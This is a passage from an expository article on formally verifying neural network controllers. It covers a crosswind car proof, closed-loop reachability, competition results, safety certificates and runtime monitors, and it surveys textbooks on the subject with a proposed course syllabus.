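A verifier handles only the third step. The first does not involve a network at all, and follows from the car's equations of motion, which Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, give as:

```
new wind     = wind + shift
new position = position + velocity + new wind
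new reading  = new position + sensor error
new velocity = velocity + c(new reading, old reading)
```

Suppose the car was at p1 and is now at p2, with sensor errors e1 and e2, and the wind then shifts by d. The equations give the next position as p3 = 2·p2 − p1 + c + d. The controller's property means that c equals −2·(p2 + e2) + (p1 + e1) + r, where r is between −1.25 and 1.25. Substituting this cancels both positions:

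```
p3 = r + d + e1 − 2·e2
|p3| < 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3
```

The car is therefore still on the road, its next reading is within 3.25 metres, and the same argument applies to the step after that. If the car starts in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways speed, it never leaves. But the proof needs the full width of the road. With a sensor error of up to 0.3 metres, the limit would be 3.15 and the proof would fail, even though the network had not changed.

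The translation is easy for the car because it only rescales metres, but it is harder for inputs that are not continuous. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. A specification usually allows every value from 0 to 1, so the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no. Allowing only 0 and 1 adds an "or" to the query, and 20 such inputs would produce about a million combinations.

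### Passing the result to a proof assistant

Daggitt and colleagues proved the first step in Agda. Proof assistants like Agda handle this kind of argument well but scale poorly to large networks. The largest network verified entirely inside one has a few hundred neurons. Vehicle therefore sends the third step to Marabou and exports the result to Agda. There, the network appears as a function with no definition, and Agda accepts its property from Vehicle without proving it.

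Agda may recheck a proof several times a minute while someone is working on it, so rerunning Marabou each time would be too slow. Vehicle instead stores Marabou's answer with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and recomputes the hash at each recheck. If someone has retrained the network, the hash no longer matches and the safety proof fails until the new network passes verification.

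The final theorem depends on Marabou having no bug that affects the answer, on the network behaving as it would in real arithmetic, and on Vehicle working correctly. Daggitt and colleagues proved Vehicle's translation into verifier queries correct, but not its export to Agda. They want to replace the hashes with certificates that Agda can check itself. They believe this was the first modular proof of a complete system to combine a network verifier with a proof assistant, and they describe the car as a toy scenario.

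### Following the system step by step

The positions in the car example cancel, which is rare. For most systems, tools use closed-loop verification. They start with the set of possible initial states, bound the network's output over that set, and compute a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next control step. That new set becomes the starting set for the following step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers.

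Suppose a cart is x metres from a wall, with x between 1 and 2, and a network moves it by f(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) at each step. Each step halves the distance, so the cart never hits the wall. Interval arithmetic bounds f(x) between −1 and −0.5, and adding this to x gives a range of 0 to 1.5 for the new distance. In the second step, f(x) lies between −0.75 and 0, and the range becomes −0.75 to 1.5, which includes positions behind the wall.

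| Method | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Intervals | 0 to 1.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| Intervals, with the starting set cut at 1.5 | 0.25 to 1.25 | −0.25 to 1 |
| Linear bounds in terms of the starting x | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The true range halves at each step, but the computed interval grows by 50% because the interval method doesn't account for the network moving the cart farther when the cart is farther away. Splitting the starting set in two reduces the error, but not enough to prove the property. Linear bounds are exact here because the ReLU is stable. An unstable neuron would add some error, and the next step would start from the enlarged set.

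Real machines also move between control steps. Tools usually hold the network's output constant until the next step and compute a set that contains the solution of the machine's differential equations. This set is commonly a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved sets. JuliaReach combines ordinary zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the physics, and CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, uses CROWN with intervals or polytopes.

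| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | Proved for all three |
| Simple car model | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Avoid a near collision for 10 s | Depends on the starting climb rate |
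| Single pendulum | Stay within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved by three tools, violated according to immrax |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | Stay within limits for 1 s or 0.4 s | Proved for one, violated for the other |
| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | Violated |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach a target height and stay there, over 5 s | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
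| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Proved for both |
| Cart balancing a pole | Hold the pole upright from 8 to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, and the results were essentially the same as in 2025. Repeated control steps seem to make verification harder than network size does. The controller for the pole acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 steps. CORA completed the proof only after reducing the starting range in each of the four dimensions to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

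Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with the distance between the two craft. The small margin between the craft's speed and the limit probably matters too. At the closest and fastest starting point, the craft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate looks like a violation. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting speeds.

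The training method affected verification time as much as the choice of tool did. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could finish only with a starting set 100 times smaller in each direction.

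Two results show how much depends on the model of the system around the network. For the single pendulum, immrax modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and found a violation where the other tools proved the requirement. (It used the same model for attitude control, where its results table lists a violation but the accompanying text reports a proof.) In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools analyzed only two fixed rules for choosing it. One always picks the middle acceleration, and the other picks whichever brings the aircraft closer at that step. Neither covers a pilot who varies the choice, which could change the network's later advice.

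### Certificates for all time

A proof that covers only 5 seconds of driving is of limited use for a car that drives for hours. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a certificate, a function of the system's state that satisfies certain conditions at every step.

A barrier function separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must be positive at every starting state and negative or zero at every unsafe state, and a step from a state where it is positive must lead to another such state. A Lyapunov function shows that the system is stable. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Turing's 1949 proof used the same two ideas, since the barrier corresponds to his assertion that stays true on every pass through the loop and the Lyapunov function to his quantity that keeps falling.

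For the cart, x itself can serve as both functions. The verifier has to prove that 0 < x + f(x) < x whenever 0 < x ≤ 2. Proving this for a single step is enough to show that the cart always gets closer to the wall and never reaches it. Error doesn't accumulate because the verifier doesn't feed the result of one step into the next.

For more complicated systems, the certificate is often a second neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop in which a learner proposes a candidate from sample states, and a verifier either proves that the candidate meets the certificate's conditions or returns a counterexample for the next round of training. The method works on a wide range of problems, but the loop is not guaranteed to end with a valid certificate.

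Two problem sets in the 2026 network competition involve checking finished certificates. In the lsnc problems for a simulated quadrotor, each property requires V to fall throughout a randomly chosen ring, c1 < V(x) < c2. The ring leaves out the area around the target, where V is close to zero and its decrease is too small to prove. Proving one property therefore shows only part of stability, and a full proof needs rings that together cover the whole region.

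The cersyve problems cover an entire bounded state space. According to Ladner and colleagues, each problem merges the certificate, the controller, the safety constraint and the system's motion into one network. The verifier must show that every state the certificate accepts is safe, and that the certificate also accepts the next state. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. For one of the full collection's nine control tasks, a robot dog, *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) fitted a neural network to the robot's motion, as the lsnc problems do for the quadrotor. A proof therefore covers only the fitted model.

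### Reusing a proof from control theory

Sometimes control engineers have already proved which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from such a proof about a control envelope, which specifies the allowed actions in each state. For adaptive cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations only if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards. Differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that include differential equations, can show that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The verifier then has to prove only that the network always picks an allowed action.

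These conditions are usually nonlinear, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and most verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues approximate the conditions with linear pieces, run nnenum on the resulting queries, and check any counterexamples against the exact formulas.

They applied this to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs each, and considered intruders in level flight. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six had between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb, and the network reversed it to a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

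The analysis covers relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, while the ARCH-COMP benchmark for similar networks starts from a range of only four feet. But the two positive results do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, so they do not rule out a collision after the network wrongly reports no danger. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples even for these two networks when the intruder climbs or descends.

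They also trained a network to steer a zeppelin in wind. It performed very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely gusts.

### When the input comes from a camera

Closed-loop verification requires knowing what input the network will receive in each state. A distance sensor returns roughly the distance, but no formula gives the image a camera will record. An earlier study, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, addressed this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the study replaced the camera with a generative model and joined it to the controller, as in the cGAN problems. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that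 represent changes in the surroundings.

In the competition's LinearizeNN problems, tools check whether this network's steering command stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60, returning "holds" for 59 and "violated" for one, but one of the nine, SobolBox, only samples inputs and does not prove its "holds" results. Once such a property is proved, a closed-loop tool can use the linear formula and its margin in place of both the image generator and the controller, which makes the remaining analysis much easier.

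The guarantee for the real aircraft assumes that, in every state, the generator can produce an image that affects the controller in the same way as the camera's image would. The generator would have to represent the effects of every shadow, puddle and worn marking with two numbers. The limits on those numbers also restrict which scenes the proof covers. If training sampled both uniformly from −1 to 1, for example, the range from −0.8 to 0.8 would cover only 64% of the scenes the generator learned to produce. A single image outside the model can also invalidate the guarantee from that point on, because the resulting steering error may take the aircraft into a state that the proof didn't consider.

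### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the machine is running. They can also use Teuber and colleagues' conditions to test each action before the machine carries it out. The Simplex architecture replaces an unsafe action with one from a verified backup controller. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking a certificate during operation, but only for states the system could reach within a short time. This takes far less computation than proving it for every state.

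The car in the crosswind shows what a monitor can and cannot detect. It cannot measure the wind shift or the sensor error directly, but it knows the last three readings, s1, s2 and s3, and the controller's last command c. From the equations of motion,

```
s3 − 2·s2 + s1 − c = d + e3 − 2·e2 + e1
```

If the assumptions hold, the right side is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in either direction. A larger value proves that the wind or the sensor has exceeded its limit, and the car can then slow down or hand over control. This check would miss some violations, such as a wind shift of 1.5 with an accurate sensor.

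A badly calibrated sensor is worse. If every reading is exactly 1 metre too high, the three errors cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0) and the monitor detects nothing unusual. The car's position is then r + d − 1, which can reach almost −3.25, a quarter of a metre off the road. To catch the miscalibration, the car needs a second, independent measurement of its position.

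## What a textbook on the subject has to teach

A textbook on verifying neural networks has to explain machine learning, logic and control theory from the beginning, because few readers have studied all three. Proving that a car with a neural controller stays on the road takes some of each. Verification researchers seldom know how developers train a network, so they may spend months on a faster solver for a network that retraining would have made easy to verify. Deep-learning researchers seldom know logic or program analysis, and may call a network robust because an attack on it failed, though another might succeed.

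### The 2021 textbook

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* was the first textbook on the subject. Albarghouthi wrote it for first-year graduate students and senior undergraduates who may know neither neural networks nor formal verification, with help from students on a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Liu, Arnon and colleagues had already published *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which the bookseller Schweitzer Online dates to February of that year. Albarghouthi refers readers to that book, which is written for specialists, for a comprehensive survey with code.

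In the published version, Albarghouthi spends 30 pages defining networks as graphs and introducing a language for properties. The next 51 pages cover constraint-based methods, from propositional logic through DPLL and simplex to Reluplex. Another 57 cover abstraction-based methods, starting with intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra, then robustness for images and text, and finally training with abstract bounds. Readers can skip the constraint-based part and still follow the rest.

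That division is dated, because the leading verifiers now combine fast bounds with case splitting, and readers need both halves to understand how they work. Another weakness is that the book doesn't explain training until page 129. The order is logical, since a verifier takes the weights as given, but readers from program verification get through most of the book before learning that the training method can determine whether a proof succeeds. The book is still in use. A student at UCLA posted reading notes, *Neural Network & Correctness* (2025), after an adviser assigned it for a project on verifying AI systems.

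The closing chapter describes what remained unsolved in 2021. According to Albarghouthi, researchers seldom discussed how to find the right properties to verify. Most research used distance to limit how much an input could change, which makes little sense for text or source code. Networks were growing quickly, while constraint solvers scaled badly and abstractions lost precision with each added operation. A self-driving car also contains cameras, encoders and actuators, which may each need a different verification technique. Controllers need proofs by induction over arbitrarily many steps, and some keep learning while they run. Albarghouthi also mentions randomised smoothing as a recent way to get probabilistic guarantees.

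The chapter describes an attack on training data, which verifying a finished network does not address. Suppose an attacker adds a pointless line, such as one that prints "LOL", to some harmless programs in a malware detector's training data. The network may learn to treat that line as a sign of safety, and the attacker can then put it into real malware. Ruling this out requires a proof about the training algorithm, and researchers had begun to attempt such proofs only for simple models.

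### Other books and courses

In their survey, Liu and colleagues sort verification methods into reachability, optimisation and search, and present them in one notation with short implementations in Julia. This makes the survey a good reference but a hard place to start. The code is for teaching and can differ from the original tools. For example, Liu and colleagues warn that their version of DLV, a 2017 verifier for image classifiers, is not complete, although the original is. The survey does not cover training, closed-loop systems or rounding errors.

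Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on the ACAS Xu networks and on that survey, has since written a textbook about validating whole systems, *Algorithms for Validation*, with Katz and colleagues. It first explains how to formulate a validation problem, then covers finding failures by sampling, estimating how likely they are, formal methods and runtime monitoring, in that order. Schweitzer Online lists it at 442 pages, with a planned MIT Press publication date of November 2026. A free PDF was already available by JuliaCon 2025, where a speaker taught some of the book's methods through interactive notebooks on aircraft collision avoidance. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows the book's order and requires only basic probability, multivariable calculus and fluent programming.

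*Machine Learning Safety* (2023), by Huang, Jin and Ruan, also covers more than verification. *ACPS Group Research*, a set of slides from the University of Liverpool, places the book under the heading "Lifecycle", between analysis techniques and assurance.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes for a master's course in Paris, takes a theoretical approach. Bollig defines a specification language for ReLU networks and proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a property written in that language holds. The proof represents real numbers as infinite strings and uses automata to read them. For recurrent networks, Bollig shows that even a basic question, the emptiness problem, is undecidable. Albarghouthi's method of writing out the loop avoids this only by fixing the input length.

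The lectures in the University of Illinois' spring 2025 *course schedule* come closest to current tools. The first weeks cover invariants, satisfiability and simplex. The next lectures cover integer programming, bound propagation, branch and bound, and real verifiers, followed by eleven on physical and timed systems.

In the table, a dash means that the topic does not appear in the contents list or public description.

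| Topic | Albarghouthi | Liu and colleagues | Kochenderfer and colleagues | Bollig | Illinois course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing properties | One chapter | One section | Opening part | One section, with a formal language | Invariants, in the first lectures |
| Logic and constraint solving | Four chapters | Several sections | – | Decidability proofs | About four lectures |
| Bounds on sets of inputs | Three chapters | Several chapters | Reachability | – | One lecture |
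| Branch and bound | – | One section | – | – | One lecture |
| Testing and failure rates | – | Left out | A main subject | – | Part of one lecture |
| Training for verification | One chapter | Left out | – | – | Part of one lecture |
| Rounding errors | – | Left out | – | – | – |
| Closed-loop systems | Open problem | Left out | A main subject | Introduction only | Eleven lectures |
| Transformers | – | – | – | One chapter | – |
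| Proof certificates, certification practice | – | – | – | – | – |

### What a current book has to add

Textbooks most urgently need to add branch and bound on graphics processors. β-CROWN, which uses this method, came out in the same year as Albarghouthi's book, where the last solver covered is Reluplex. A student who learns only what is in that book will not be able to tell from a modern verifier's log whether a run is worth continuing.

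Students also need to learn a specification language, because verification tools read specifications from files. The obvious choice is VNN-LIB 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, because the competition is moving to it. For specifications longer than a few lines, students should also learn Vehicle or CAISAR.

Rounding errors and proof certificates belong in a chapter on whether to trust a verifier's answer. Albarghouthi cites Jia and Rinard's attack but gives rounding no section of its own. Differences between machines are large enough to matter, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy across devices once it included camera noise and image processing. They also note that ONNX Runtime, unlike PyTorch, does not let users fix which algorithms it uses. Certificates are easy to teach because a student can check a small one by hand.

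A textbook now needs a full chapter on closed-loop systems, which were still an open problem in the 2021 book, because there are now tools that students can run. The chapter should also cover what to do when the assumptions behind a proof may fail. The TU Graz course *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers monitoring, testing and shielding for this purpose.

Readers interested in language models will expect a chapter on transformers. A two-token example is enough to show why bounds on attention become loose, and it may keep students from planning proofs that no tool can complete.

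The last addition is certification practice, since someone outside the project has to accept the proof. The aviation standard for machine learning is still unfinished, so teaching students how to argue from a proof to a safety claim makes more sense than teaching them the standard's particular objectives.

### Specification first or algorithms first

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have prioritised efficient algorithms and treated language support as secondary. They do not discuss teaching, but a course could reverse these priorities by starting with what the whole system must do, then working out what the network must do, and treating the verifier as a black box. The example of the car in the crosswind shows that this is possible, because the proof about the car needs only school algebra once we assume that the network has the required property.

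Haoze (Andrew) Wu's course at Amherst College, *Neural Safety Net* (2025), starts with specification. Students examine definitions of safety and how to state them formally, then explore techniques for verifying and enforcing them. The only prerequisite is one introductory computer science course.

The best argument for this order is that no algorithm can correct a badly chosen property, such as property 2 of ACAS Xu. Writing a verifier is also becoming a more common skill, as Vibecheck showed.

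However, people who don't know what verifiers can do tend to write properties that no tool can settle, as even the Collins engineers did at first. Algorithms also stay useful for longer than file formats. Abstract interpretation dates from 1977, while VNN-LIB has already needed a second version. The Illinois course teaches the algorithms thoroughly, and two of its past students, Duo Zhou and Jorge Chavez, later published Clip-and-Verify.

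Starting with algorithms works well for future tool builders, but a textbook for the mixed audience Albarghouthi had in mind should start with specification, because every reader will have to write or judge a property and only some will write a solver. The full treatment of systems has to wait, because students cannot follow most closed-loop proofs until they can bound a network's outputs. A book could therefore open with the car example, move quickly to writing properties, and return to systems after the algorithms.

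### A network for the whole book

A small network that comes back in every chapter would let readers compare the methods. Bollig's notes contain a good candidate. They start with a network of three ReLUs that computes exactly the larger of two numbers, then give one with the same structure but different weights:

```
h1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2)
h2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)
h3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)
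y  = 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07
```

Bollig gives outputs of 3.049 at (3, 2) and 9.026 at (4, 9), and observes that it is less clear what this network computes. It seems to be a slightly inaccurate maximum. Computing a maximum doesn't require a network, but the maximum has an exact definition, so students can check every answer themselves.

Suppose the property is that y stays within 0.1 of the larger input when both inputs are between 0 and 10. On most of this square, y is never more than 0.07 too high or 0.006 too low. But when x2 is less than x1/11.3, h2 is zero and the error can be much larger. At (10, 0), y is 10.853. Violations cover 3.8% of the square, so 20 random tests would miss them all 46% of the time. A gradient attack with small steps reaches (10, 0) from nearly every start where x1 is larger than x2. From the other half, it ends at (0, 0), where the error is only 0.07.

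When both inputs are at least 1, only h3 is unstable, and the property holds. Intervals give a range of 0.31 to 19.74 for y, which is far too wide to prove it. A student can show that y is at least x1 − 0.1 by replacing h3 with a linear lower bound of slope 1, but showing that y is at least x2 − 0.1 requires a different slope, such as 0. This is why α-CROWN searches for slopes instead of using a fixed rule.

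The student cannot prove that y is not too high with any choice of upper line, because at (5.5, 5.5) h3 is 0 but its triangle allows any value up to 4.635. The student has to complete the proof by splitting on h3 into two cases. If h3 is inactive, y is at most x2 + 0.0624, and if it is active, y is at most x1 + 0.0624.

### Chapters and exercises

The small network is enough for hand calculations. For work with real tools, the ACAS Xu networks are a natural second example because they have only five inputs and many years of published results.

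| Chapter | What the reader should be able to do | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Networks and systems | Compute a network's output and explain how training set its weights | Train a network to find the larger of two numbers, then look for its worst error |
| 2. Properties | Turn an English requirement into a precondition and postcondition | Write the 0.1 limit in VNN-LIB 2.0 and test the file for contradictions |
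| 3. Attacks | Find a counterexample and confirm it | Attack the small network from 20 starting points and run the worst input in ONNX Runtime |
| 4. Bounds | Compute intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds by hand | Find the slopes that prove the lower limits on y |
| 5. Splitting into cases | Decide from a log whether a run will finish | Split on h3, then run α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu property 3 |
| 6. Training | Weigh accuracy against provability | Train a digit classifier with and without interval bounds and compare certified accuracy |
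| 7. Large networks | Recognise when a full proof is out of reach and choose a weaker guarantee | Bound an attention layer with two tokens, then certify an image by randomised smoothing |
| 8. Checking the answer | State which file and which arithmetic a proof covers | Set the limit on the error to exactly 0.0624 and see whether 32-bit arithmetic breaks it |
| 9. Closed-loop systems | Derive a network's property from a system's requirement | Prove the crosswind car safe in Vehicle, then raise the sensor error to 0.3 metres |
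| 10. Certification | Write a safety argument that an outsider can examine | Argue for one ACAS Xu network and let another student look for gaps |

Logic and simplex would get much less space than in the 2021 book and move into chapter 5. They should stay because NeuralSAT builds on DPLL(T) and the certificates in chapter 8 depend on linear constraints. Readers who want the decidability proofs can go to Bollig's notes.

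SuperSimple, which never splits into cases, would suit chapter 4. In chapter 5, students could add splitting to it and see which further properties it can prove. This would teach them more than running a finished tool, though they need to do both. The tutorial *Order Leading Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification* similarly combines theory with a practical session on an open-source tool.

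Some exercises should end in "violated" or "unknown". Students who see only successful proofs will not learn to tell a false property from a loose bound, which they will often have to do in practice.
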